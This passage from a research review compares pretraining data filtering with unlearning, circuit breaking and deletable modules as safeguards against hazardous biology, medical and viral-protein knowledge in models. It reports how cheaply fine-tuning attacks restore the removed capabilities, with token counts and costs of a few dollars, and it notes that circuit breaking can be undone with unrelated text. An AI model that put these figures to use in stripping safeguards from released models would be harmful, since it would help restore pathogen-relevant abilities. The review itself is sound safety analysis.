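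The trend itself is clear. Both kinds of filtering had a bigger effect on larger models. Loss tends to follow a power law, so the unfiltered models' loss is roughly $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the filtered models' is $bC^{-\beta}$, where $C$ is the computation used for training and the other letters are constants. Rathi and Radford found that $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$ on medical text, meaning that filtered models improve more slowly. Finding the $C_b$ at which the two losses match gives

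$$S = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

Since the exponent of $C$ is positive, the slowdown keeps growing as developers train larger models, for as long as both power laws hold.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a similar trend and suggested a reason. A small model gets better at medical text mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from any text. A larger model has already learned most of that, so more of its improvement comes from material specific to the subject, which a filtered model can't get from other text.

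If they are right, the trend favors filtering virology but possibly not filtering planning. The gap grows only if the target domain contains a lot that a model can't learn from other text. Planning may not meet that condition, because it appears in so many kinds of ordinary text. The trend could also reverse for technical subjects. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

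### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering produces a model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer who wants one version with virology knowledge for vetted laboratories and another without it for everyone else has to train two models. Roland and colleagues developed a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) that gets a similar result from one training run.

A language model consists of many layers, most of which contain a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM adds several much smaller blocks, or modules, to each layer, with one for each sensitive subject. If $E_1$ is the main block and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, the output for an input $h$ is

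$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h)$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if a block is on and 0 if it is off. The main block is always on. When the training text is about virology, the program also switches on the virology module and always updates it. It updates the rest of the model only some of the time, about half in the most realistic experiment. More frequent updates make the model better at virology but spread the knowledge more widely. During general training, the program sometimes switches on a random module, so that the main block learns to work with or without it. Once training is over, the developer can delete the virology module, and much of what the model knows about virology goes with it.

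Roland and colleagues measured the result with a compute ratio, which is roughly the inverse of the slowdown. A ratio of 0.6 on a subject means the model is as good at it as an ordinary model was 60% of the way through training. They first tested GRAM on a small model trained on children's stories sorted by topic. On topics they kept, GRAM had a ratio of 0.95, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one topic they removed, stories about deadlines, the ratios were 0.61 and 0.65.

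GRAM closely matched filtering on stories about deadlines, but neither removed much capability. A ratio of 0.61 is a slowdown by a factor of only about 1.6. The model was tiny, which probably explains part of this, but stories about deadlines also use much the same language as other stories. Even perfect filtering may do little when the target overlaps so heavily with the rest of the training data.

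The more realistic test used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or private code. Deleting a subject's module weakened the model in that subject about as much as never training on it, with little effect on general performance. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that one training run gives 16 versions of the model, because each of the four modules can be switched on or off.

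GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the gap between models that knew a removed subject and models that didn't widened with size. The evidence is weaker for the larger models. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion weights and above, and the largest GRAM model did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept, which they attribute to its training settings.

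When only half the training data was labelled, GRAM beat filtering, with an average compute ratio of 0.60 on removed subjects compared with 0.85 for filtering. A filter has to treat unlabelled virology as ordinary text, so the model learns it. GRAM switches on every module for unlabelled text, and Roland and colleagues suspect that a module already specialised in virology then absorbs most of what the model learns from it. This could help with a skill like planning, which would be very hard to label completely.

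Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The experiments measured how well models predicted text, so they don't show whether deleting the Lisp module would stop a model from writing working Lisp programs. They also don't show what happens after post-training.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with a simpler approach, in which they trained a model on the general text alone and then taught it each sensitive subject through a small set of added weights. This approach matched filtering about as well as GRAM did. It also shows that a subject can be added after pretraining with little data, since the text for each subject was about a quarter of 1% the size of the general text.

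## How much fine-tuning brings a filtered capability back?

Researchers measure a filter's durability by fine-tuning a filtered model on text about the missing subject, as an attacker might, and recording how quickly it catches up with an unfiltered one. This adversarial fine-tuning has taken from about 100,000 tokens to more than a billion, and the computing time has cost from a fraction of a cent to about 80 dollars. Much of that variation comes from researchers defining recovery differently.

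### Filtering compared with safeguards added later

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them on the same WMDP biology papers they had used to build the blocklist. The attack made two passes through the papers, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 updates. They ran it four times, twice changing every weight and twice training only a small set of added weights, and averaged the results. In the ten earlier studies they list for comparison, the longest attack ran for 3,000 updates and most ran for fewer than 1,600.

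The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking. The claim of a more than tenfold advantage is based on the number of fine-tuning updates, since attackers usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred updates.

O'Brien and colleagues say that their filtered models resisted 10,000 updates of fine-tuning. The models still trailed the unfiltered one when the researchers stopped the attack at that point, so the experiment doesn't show how many updates a full recovery would take. Maiwald and colleagues later describe it less accurately, as showing that it takes up to 10,000 updates to recover the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues plot the scores as curves without listing the final values, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap had closed. They also acknowledge that a better attack would probably have recovered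 more of the lost performance.

Rosati and colleagues, who dispute why recovery is slow, report final scores for a much shorter attack on the same models. After 293 updates, the strongly filtered model answered 45.3% of held-out biology questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered one.

Filtering and circuit breaking differ most clearly when the fine-tuning has nothing to do with biology. When O'Brien and colleagues repeated their attack with Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers, the circuit-broken model soon regained its hidden knowledge, but the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. Someone could therefore undo circuit breaking without any biology papers, or even by accident.

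Other groups have compared filtering with unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses or hides something it has learned. A common method is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which trains the model to respond to the unwanted subject with nearly random internal activity. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until each predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion weights, the model filtered by token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, compared with 3 times for loss masking and 1.5 times for document filtering. Their headline claim that filtering is ten times more robust than unlearning therefore applies to token removal, but not to document filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues used.

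*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) found a larger advantage for document filtering. The researchers trained small models (254 million weights) on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and compared ways of removing biology. The RMU model caught up with the unfiltered one after training on 13 million tokens of biology. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and the environment as well needed 92 million. The researchers' own method, which confines biology to a small part of the network and then deletes that part, also needed 92 million.

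Roland and colleagues measured how much of a capability returns after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, rather than how long full recovery takes. They fine-tuned every model on the same sample of about half a million tokens on the missing subject. Filtering and their deletable modules limited recovery about equally well, and both did substantially better than unlearning. They regard this as a test against an attacker with limited means, and they expect even filtered models to recover at least partly if the attacker has much more data or computing power.

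All of these studies found that filtering lasts 1.5 to more than 10 times as long as unlearning. But unlearning is easy to undo, so a safeguard can outlast it and still take little fine-tuning to remove.

### Full recovery in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues kept fine-tuning their filtered protein language models on viral sequences until they caught up with the unfiltered ones. A protein language model learns by filling in hidden letters in a protein's sequence, where each letter stands for an amino acid. The researchers trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on about 315 billion tokens each. For the filtered models, they removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data.

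At every size, the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one at filling in viral sequences. The largest model needed the most compute, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). The researchers estimate that this takes 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, and costs $47 to $79. They give ranges because they tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning.

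A second test measured how well the models could predict the laboratory-measured effects of mutations. The largest model needed only 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs to recover on this test, or about $16 to $23 at the same price.

Someone interested in dangerous viruses might pay even less. The model with 650 million weights needed the most fine-tuning, 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs, to recover on unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. It needed 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs for a group of especially worrying pathogens. On influenza A and other viruses that infect humans, it had already caught up by the first test, after at most 0.6 exaFLOPs, or about 2 dollars.

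The recovery also seems to be real. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the recovered and unfiltered models further on laboratory measurements, the two performed almost equally well on viral proteins. The attack made the 650-million-weight model slightly worse at other proteins, but that loss was less than a tenth of the gap it had closed.

Even fine-tuning on permitted data restored some of the filtered capability. After training on measurements of non-viral proteins alone, the largest filtered model had closed 63% of the original gap in predicting viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so it stayed clearly ahead. In the biology experiment, by contrast, fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles restored nothing. Training on a closely related subject may recover more of a filtered capability than training on unrelated text.

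### Suppressing the subject during pretraining

Filtering keeps a model from learning a subject during pretraining but doesn't make the subject hard to learn later. *DETER* (November 2026) tests whether a developer can do better by also training the model against the subject throughout pretraining. It targets medicine, as Rathi and Radford's experiments did, and uses models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights.

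If $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error on a piece of text and $\eta$ is the learning rate, an ordinary training update moves the weights $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{allowed}}(\theta)$$

Suppression reverses the sign and uses medical text:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{medical}}(\theta)$$

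This is called gradient ascent, and it makes the medical text harder to predict. In the main experiments, a document filter first removes the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary updates, training takes one suppression step, using only the most medical quarter of what the filter removed. The strength of this step, $c$, is 5 for most models and 3 for the largest.

An attacker then fine-tunes each model on medical papers until it predicts new ones as well as an unfiltered model does. The table shows how many million tokens this takes. Here RMU is added to document filtering, so it does no worse than filtering alone.

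| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, recovery takes about 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone. Suppression barely affects the model's error on general text, but the error increases somewhat more on biology text, which overlaps with medicine.

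Choosing a method by its scores before the attack would have led to the wrong choice. At the largest size, the RMU model was worse at medical questions than the suppressed model, yet it recovered with a fourteenth as many tokens. A side experiment showed the same problem even more clearly. Training programs keep running averages of recent updates to steady the next one. When ordinary training and suppression shared these averages, the model did far worse on medicine, but nearly all of the additional loss in performance disappeared within the first few updates of the attack. Sharing the averages also severely damaged performance in biology, and keeping them separate avoided most of that damage.

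Combining filtering with added training material doesn't always help. The false biology that O'Brien and colleagues tried slowed fine-tuning attacks only slightly, and only on multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent instead lowers the probability of the real text without specifying a replacement. *DETER* compares it with six alternatives, several of which do specify a replacement, and gradient ascent gives the best balance between resistance to fine-tuning and general ability.

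Suppression also works better when it starts late. In the model with 521 million weights, recovery took 13.5 times as long as with filtering alone when suppression ran from the beginning of training, and 16 times as long when it began 60% of the way through. The later start did more harm to the model's performance in biology.

These results come from one pretraining run per model, and the advantage depends on the test. In a longer attack on the two largest models, the suppressed ones stayed worse at medical questions than models with document filtering alone, but by the end they had no advantage over token filtering. Every model in the table also matched the unfiltered model at predicting medical papers within the attacker's budget.

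### Tokens, shares and dollars

To compare these attacks, it helps to put them in the same units. One unit is the share of pretraining, meaning the tokens used in the attack divided by the tokens used to train the model in the first place. For the biology study, this is 305 million out of 550 billion:

$$\frac{3.05\times10^{8}}{5.5\times10^{11}} \approx 0.055\%$$

The largest model in *DETER* trained on about 20 billion tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is about 0.0005% of its pretraining and 2.09 million is about 0.01%.

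Cost depends on the size of the model as well. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so an attack with $D$ tokens on a model with $N$ weights needs about

$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations. For the biology attack, $6 \times 6.9\times10^{9} \times 3.05\times10^{8}$ is about 12.6 exaFLOPs. Maiwald and colleagues assume that an hour on an H100 costs 4 dollars and that the chip runs at 34% of its top speed, which works out at about $3.30 per exaFLOP. The biology attack would then cost about 42 dollars, a little less than their own estimate of 50, which they base on how long the attack took. By comparison, pretraining one of the biology models took 15,632 hours of H100 time, or about 62,500 dollars at the same price.

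The table applies this arithmetic to the experiments that report a number of tokens. It leaves out the cost of obtaining the data.

| Study and safeguard | Weights | Subject removed | Tokens on that subject | Share of pretraining | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, document filtering | 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology | 305 million, not fully recovered | 0.055% | About $50 |
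| Maiwald and colleagues, all viral proteins removed | 3 billion | Viral proteins | 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 0.25% to 0.4% | $47 to $79 |
| Shilov and colleagues, strict document filtering | 254 million | Biology | 92 million | 2.5% | About $1 |
| *DETER*, document filtering | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | A fifth of a cent |
| *DETER*, filtering and suppression | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million | 0.01% | 4 cents |

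The biology attack and the most compute-intensive protein attack used similar amounts of computation. O'Brien and colleagues present the biology result as evidence of resistance, while Maiwald and colleagues present the protein result as evidence that filtering isn't durable. Their conclusions differ partly because only the protein model caught up completely, and partly because they apply different standards. O'Brien's group asks whether filtering outlasts other safeguards, and Maiwald's group asks whether an attacker would have the resources to undo it.

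The smallest figures in the table are the easiest to misread. The biology papers in the WMDP collection average about 6,200 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers. A model probably could not learn from 16 papers what an unfiltered model had learned about medicine from a fifth of its training text.

The likely explanation is that the attacker had a weak baseline to match. The unfiltered model in *DETER* had trained on educational web pages and received no extra training on medical papers, while the filtered model trained on medical papers and was then tested on predicting more of them. Some of its improvement probably came from learning how such papers are written, which would help it match the unfiltered model's average error while still knowing much less medicine.

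Shilov and colleagues set a harder target for recovery, because their unfiltered model had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, the same kind of text that the attacker used. Biology made up 3.7% of their data, or about 137 million tokens. Assuming the unfiltered model trained on each article once, the strictly filtered model needed about two-thirds as much biology text to recover the subject. Recovery in this experiment was close to learning biology from scratch, and it took little compute only because the model was tiny.

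The biology study used test questions instead of prediction error, but its unfiltered model knew little biology. Filtering would remove far more knowledge from a leading model, so an attacker would have far more to restore. A 50-dollar attack on a model that weak is therefore weak evidence of what it would cost to restore expert knowledge to a leading one.

A fairer comparison would fine-tune the filtered and unfiltered models on the same text and measure when the filtered one catches up, using questions that require knowledge and not just familiarity with a style of writing. Rosati and colleagues' short attack gives both models the same fine-tuning, but it ends long before the filtered one catches up.

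### Do larger models take longer to restore?

Openly released models can be hundreds of times larger than the ones in these experiments, so it matters how the computation needed for recovery changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their pretraining computation to recover, but Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models need a larger share.

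Part of this disagreement comes from how the two groups trained their models. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. The models in *DETER* also got more text as they grew, and the results for document filtering show how much the choice of unit matters. From the smallest model to the largest:

- the number of tokens needed for recovery fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million;
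- the share of pretraining fell by a factor of about 12, because the larger model had trained on about nine times as much text;
- the computation rose by a factor of about 7, because each token costs more to process in a larger model.

A fall in fine-tuning's share of pretraining is not necessarily bad for the defender, because the attacker pays for the total computation. With suppression, the largest model needed five times as many fine-tuning tokens as the smallest and almost 50 times as much computation, even though the share of pretraining fell from about 0.017% to 0.01%.

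There is still disagreement about how many tokens it takes to restore a filtered capability. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer, because they learn more from each update. The larger models did learn faster, but filtering had also left them further behind, so they needed more tokens.

Their evidence for this is less clear at the top of the range. Dividing the computation by six operations per weight gives 0.3 to 0.5 billion tokens for the model with 150 million weights, 1.0 to 1.2 billion for the one with 650 million, and 0.8 to 1.3 billion for the one with 3 billion. The 3-billion-weight model could therefore have needed more or fewer tokens than the 650-million-weight model. The total computation clearly kept rising, but that could simply be because each token took about four times as much computation to process.

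Recovery might also require more fine-tuning after longer pretraining. The two largest protein models received fewer than a third as many pretraining updates as the original models of this type, and the damage from filtering was still growing when pretraining stopped.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of restoring a filtered capability could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. By a rough calculation, if a language model with 300 billion weights needed a billion tokens of fine-tuning to recover the capability, the attack would take about 1,800 exaFLOPs and cost about $6,000. Ten billion tokens would cost about $60,000. That sum would deter a casual misuser but not a company or a well-funded criminal group, and it is tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model. No experiment has tested filtering on a model near this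 size, so the real cost could be quite different.

### Is good data harder to get than computing power?

These dollar figures leave out the cost of the text, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be the bigger obstacle. The $200,000 spent on the WMDP datasets and tests is about 4,000 times the computing cost of one of their attacks. They suggest collecting good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. Dangerous material may be harder to collect than the WMDP papers, which are fairly harmless.

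This is a reasonable argument for some kinds of knowledge, but the 200,000 dollars overstates what an attacker would have to spend. It covered several subjects and a set of exam questions, and an attacker may want only one subject and no exam. The biology papers came from PubMed, a public database. Rathi and Radford also used public medical papers for their attacks, as did *DETER*. Maiwald and colleagues left data costs out of their estimate because most of the relevant protein sequences are public, though they warn that other kinds of data may not be.

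Filtering a public collection also leaves the removed text available in the original. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code but, out of caution, did not publish the removed documents. That caution makes sense, because a classifier that helps a developer discard documents on a subject works just as well for someone who wants to collect them. A shortage of data is a much better defence when the knowledge was never widely available, for example because it exists mainly in unpublished work or in the habits of experienced laboratory staff.

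Nobody knows how good an attacker's data has to be to restore a filtered capability. O'Brien and colleagues say that the relationship between the effort put into a dataset and its usefulness for fine-tuning is not well understood. The experiments here don't settle it, since the attackers mostly had large amounts of well-organised text on exactly the right subject. A useful test would be to attack one filtered model with several datasets, such as web pages gathered in an afternoon, a set of textbooks and a collection chosen by experts. If the web pages worked nearly as well as the experts' collection, getting the data would be no more of an obstacle than paying for the computing.

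Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data needed for dangerous tasks. Their results give this some support, because the protein models needed examples from a virus family to predict it well and did not readily learn this from other families. Such controls might work for newly sequenced pathogens but would do little for material already on thousands of websites.

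## Does the resistance come from missing knowledge, and can that knowledge be supplied another way?

A filtered model does seem to lack the removed knowledge, since O'Brien and colleagues couldn't bring it back by fine-tuning on unrelated text. The obvious explanation for the model's slow recovery is that it has to learn the subject from scratch. But missing knowledge protects a released model only if the model is slow to learn it and nobody can easily supply it another way, and there are now reasons to doubt both conditions.

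### The same answers at different learning speeds

Rosati and colleagues asked whether a developer could guarantee slow recovery by showing that a model holds no information about the excluded data. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a filter removes a set of documents completely, the weights don't depend on those documents, so the mutual information is zero. Even then, the model may have learned a lot about the subject from text that the developer kept.

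Even a model that can't do a task at all may learn it quickly. Imagine a radio with two volume knobs that both have to be up for any sound to come out. If one knob is at zero and the other is at full, the radio is silent, but turning up the first knob brings the sound back. If both are at zero, the radio is just as silent, but turning up either knob alone does nothing.

Rosati and colleagues give a mathematical version. A model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and turns an input $x$ into $abx$. The input is always 1 or −1, and the attacker wants the model to return it unchanged. The error is then

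$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$$

and training moves each weight against its slope:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = (ab-1)\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = (ab-1)\,a$$

The first model starts at $a=0$ and $b=1$, where the slopes are −1 and 0. One update with a step size of 1 raises $a$ to 1 and eliminates the error. The second model starts at $a=0$ and $b=0$, where both slopes are zero, so its weights never move. Before training, both models answer 0 to everything, and their answers contain no information about the right one. But the recovery time $\tau^{\epsilon}$, the number of updates until the error falls to $\epsilon$, is 1 for the first model and infinite for the second.

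This rules out a guarantee that looks only at information. Suppose a developer promises that any model holding an amount of information $I$ will take at least $B(I)$ updates to recover. The promise has to hold for every such model $\theta$:

$$B(I) \le \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A})$$

Since one model with $I=0$ recovers in a single update, $B(0)$ can't be more than 1, and the promise is worthless.

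Real networks that give identical answers can also learn at different speeds. Rosati and colleagues took a small language model that had unlearned how to sort certain news stories by topic. It needed 280 updates to relearn the task, while a version with different weights but identical answers needed 25. They ran that comparison only once. In a separate comparison, models that had never trained on the task learned it in about 75 updates, while models that had learned and unlearned it needed 252 on average. Models with random weights needed more than 1,000. General knowledge of language evidently makes an easy task like this much faster to learn, though it would probably help less with virology.

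A developer can also use this gap between information and speed to slow an attacker. In *DETER*, suppression made the missing subject substantially harder to relearn than filtering alone did, without excluding more documents.

### Did the advantage of filtering disappear?

Rosati and colleagues then tested the models from the biology study. They made a version of the filtered model that gave the same answers but learned faster, and a version of the unfiltered model that learned more slowly. They fine-tuned each model on 1,172 multiple-choice questions from WMDP's biology test, then tested it on another 100 held-out questions. The table gives average scores after three runs.

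| Model | Questions used for fine-tuning | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, faster-learning version | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, slower-learning version | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the questions used for fine-tuning, the filtered model's disadvantage disappeared. On the held-out questions, which better test whether a model has learned anything general, the faster version closed about 60% of the gap but still trailed by 6 points. The slower unfiltered model did slightly worse on those questions than the ordinary filtered one, even though its training data still included all the biology.

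In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien's group found is "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning that it depends on which set of weights the model has among those that give the same answers. In their closing discussion, they say more cautiously that the result limits what filtering can certify, not whether it is useful. The evidence fits the cautious version much better.

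One problem is that they report speeding up only the filtered model. They argue that a guarantee has to hold for the fastest equivalent version, so a fair comparison would use the fastest version of both the filtered and unfiltered models. If the unfiltered model gained as much from the change, the gap would return.

The attack also made only 293 updates, on exam questions, while the original attack by O'Brien and colleagues made about 10,000, on scientific papers. A model trained on exam questions can improve by learning patterns in how the exam is written. For example, always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full biology test, about what the ordinary filtered model scored on the held-out questions. With only 100 held-out questions, chance in their selection can easily move a score by 5 points, so the remaining gap could be close to zero or twice as large.

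The fairness of the comparison doesn't matter to an attacker, however, because the filtered model learned faster after a change to its weights that takes little compute. Missing knowledge therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack will need as many updates as in the biology study. It is unknown how much the same change would speed up a long attack that trains the model on scientific papers. Half of O'Brien's attacks changed only a small set of added weights, and Rosati and colleagues say such cases need their own analysis.

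Missing data still seems to matter. Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein model still performed worse on viral proteins than the unfiltered one after both received the same further training on laboratory measurements.

### Putting the answer in the prompt

Someone who wants a filtered model to use a particular fact may not have to retrain it, because a language model can use information in its prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *UnUnlearning*, a year before the biology study. They pointed out that the best possible unlearning would produce a model that had never seen the unwanted material, and even that model could use the material if a user supplied it. They concluded that developers would also have to screen a model's inputs and outputs, but anyone who holds the weights can turn that screening off.

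O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on their filtered models by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. An expert should know the answer without the abstract, while a non-expert should struggle without it but find the question trivial with it. Each model took the test closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract as well. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, so they could still understand the facts that filtering had removed when the abstract supplied them.

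Circuit breaking added protection when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. It trains a small set of extra weights to keep the model's internal activity normal on harmless text and push it in an unrelated direction on harmful text. This interferes with how the model processes the subject, which probably explains why it works on text in the prompt too. Filtered models with circuit breaking were less able to answer the biology questions, even when the abstract contained the answer. They were also more robust to prompts with 16 example questions and answers, which helped models that had only been filtered answer correctly.

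*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) found the same effect with other unlearning methods, which often stop a model from using removed information even when the prompt contains the right answer. The researchers regard this as a defect, because a legitimate user may want the model to work with a document on the subject, and they developed variants that let the model use such information when it is in the prompt. A developer releasing open weights might want the original behaviour, even though it would annoy those users.

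Every defence failed when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with the open-book test. This is unsurprising because fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking fairly quickly, and the abstract in the test then supplies the knowledge that filtering removed. Casper and colleagues say that no existing safeguard both resists tampering and stops a model from using harmful information it retrieves.

The open-book test is easy, though, because somebody had already found the right passage and the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who read it. A real project would involve finding many passages, judging which apply and working out what to do when an experiment fails. The test shows that a prompt can supply a fact, but not that it can supply an expert's judgement.

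### When the model can search for itself

An agent with a web browser can find the passages without the user's help. O'Brien and colleagues played down this risk in a footnote, reasoning that a model with a search tool would probably give people little extra help because they could use the search tool themselves.

That is reasonable if the model only summarises a few web pages. It is less convincing for an agent that can run hundreds of searches, compare the results and use them in a long task on its own. The user may not know enough to do this research well, or want to spend weeks reading.

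Studies of how much models help beginners have had mixed results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared beginners who could use language models with beginners who had only the internet. On biology tasks that didn't involve laboratory work, those with models were about four times as accurate. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them.

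In the randomised trial of laboratory work described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by contrast, access to models did not help beginners complete the main series of tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. Neither study used filtered models, so they test the footnote's general assumption, not how much a filtered agent could do.

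An agent trained on filtered data might search badly. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than other people at finding answers in their own field, and that the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test in large models. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) provides the nearest evidence, from a study of how search agents use what they already know. More than half of the agents' searches started from the model's own ideas instead of something it had found. When the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer, the agents averaged 6%, compared with 26% when they had no search tool. Even when the agents found useful evidence, they used it less than a third of the time.

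The researchers then wrote questions about obscure events from the previous 90 days, which the models couldn't have learned about in training. Scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on an older search test, although human searchers found the two about equally hard. So an agent that knows nothing about virology might waste a lot of time on bad searches. But some of these agents had scored around 70% on the older test, so they would still get a fair number of answers right after a drop of that size. The questions were also unusually hard to look up, whereas a filtered agent that needs standard virology could start with a textbook.

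Results from a released model give more reason for caution. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that web browsing substantially improves scores on biology tests, while roughly halving some of the biology data in pretraining had little effect.

Looking things up over a long task takes planning, so filtering out facts alone gives less protection the better an agent plans. If a filter could weaken planning, it would also make missing facts harder to recover by searching, which would strengthen the case for filtering agentic skills as well as facts.

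### O'Brien changes his mind

In the University of Oxford (2025) announcement of the biology study, Casper, one of its researchers, said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. Kyle O'Brien, the study's first author, was much less optimistic in fall 2026. He wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them on the missing material or put it in the prompt.

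The 2025 paper had already reported both weaknesses, but O'Brien later gave them more weight. He worried that the paper had made filtering look too good, and thought he should have stressed that it fails against someone who holds the weights. He also thought the footnote had aged badly, because he had been picturing the chatbots of summer 2025. By the time he reconsidered, he had Claude agents running his experiments around the clock. They helped him enormously even though he already knew how to program, so being able to do a task yourself doesn't mean that an agent adds little.

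O'Brien now thinks a robust safeguard would have to stop a model from learning the target knowledge or reasoning about it in context. Nobody knows how to build one, and he wants open-weight developers to invest in the research. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve.

Some readers questioned whether companies were relying on filtering. One had seen very little about it from open-weight developers. Another argued that companies advertising filtered open models tend to release weak ones anyway, so the worry was misplaced. O'Brien disagreed and pointed to Moonshot, a Chinese developer that had reduced the hacking ability of its most capable open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Another reader had become more optimistic about filtering, while O'Brien had become less so.

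His change of mind is mostly a judgement about what agents can now do with results that were already available, not new experimental evidence. He seems right about that, but his judgement doesn't contradict the finding that filtering outlasts other safeguards against fine-tuning.

### Could a model work out what was removed?

When Kyle O'Brien first announced the study online, one reader objected that a capable model could reconstruct the missing dangerous knowledge from the general science it still had. Even if a filter removed every document about explosives, a model that understands chemistry could still reason about how to release a lot of energy quickly. News reports and fiction in the training data might also contain traces of the subject. The reader argued that a developer could prevent this only by removing the underlying science or weakening the model's reasoning, and either would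 make the model much less useful.

Shumailov and colleagues use animals to illustrate the problem. Suppose a developer removes all knowledge of tigers from a model. The model still has the concepts of cats, stripes and large size, because it needs them for other animals, such as zebras. Anyone can then tell the model that a tiger is a big striped cat, and it can reason about tigers again. Removing the concept of stripes as well would damage the model's knowledge of zebras.

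The reader conceded that language models had so far been poor at this kind of invention, but that was soon out of date. Another reader thought that any model so easily kept ignorant couldn't be very intelligent. If so, successful filtering in small models is little evidence that filtering would work in larger ones.

There is little direct evidence on whether models can infer filtered knowledge from the data that remains. Rathi and Radford's filtered models clearly hadn't worked out medicine from the biology left in their training data, but they were tiny and had no training in solving problems step by step. Casper and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models can combine information from different training documents to reach conclusions that none of the documents states. Whether harmless data could give a model dangerous abilities in this way is a question they list as open.

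*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that facts a model has supposedly unlearned can reappear when it answers questions that take several steps of reasoning. This is only indirect evidence about filtering, because those models had learned the facts and may have kept them in some form, whereas a filtered model would have to derive them.

How much a model can reconstruct probably depends on the kind of knowledge that is missing. A model cannot infer the result of a particular experiment if nothing in its training data bears on it. A general method is easier to work out, because the model can start from principles and check whether each step makes sense. Much of planning consists of general methods, so a model that can reason about cause and effect and detect when a step has failed may be able to work out much of it without having read a plan.

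## Does filtering work on skills as well as on facts?

Filtering can keep a model from learning virology or medicine, but an agent depends on skills as much as on facts. Nobody has published a large, clean experiment on filtering a skill out of pretraining data. Indirect evidence suggests that skills are harder to withhold than facts, mainly because a model can pick them up from text and tasks that aren't obviously about them. Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro also suggests this, although the company filtered only the later stages of training and its test seems to have been small.

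### Facts and dispositions

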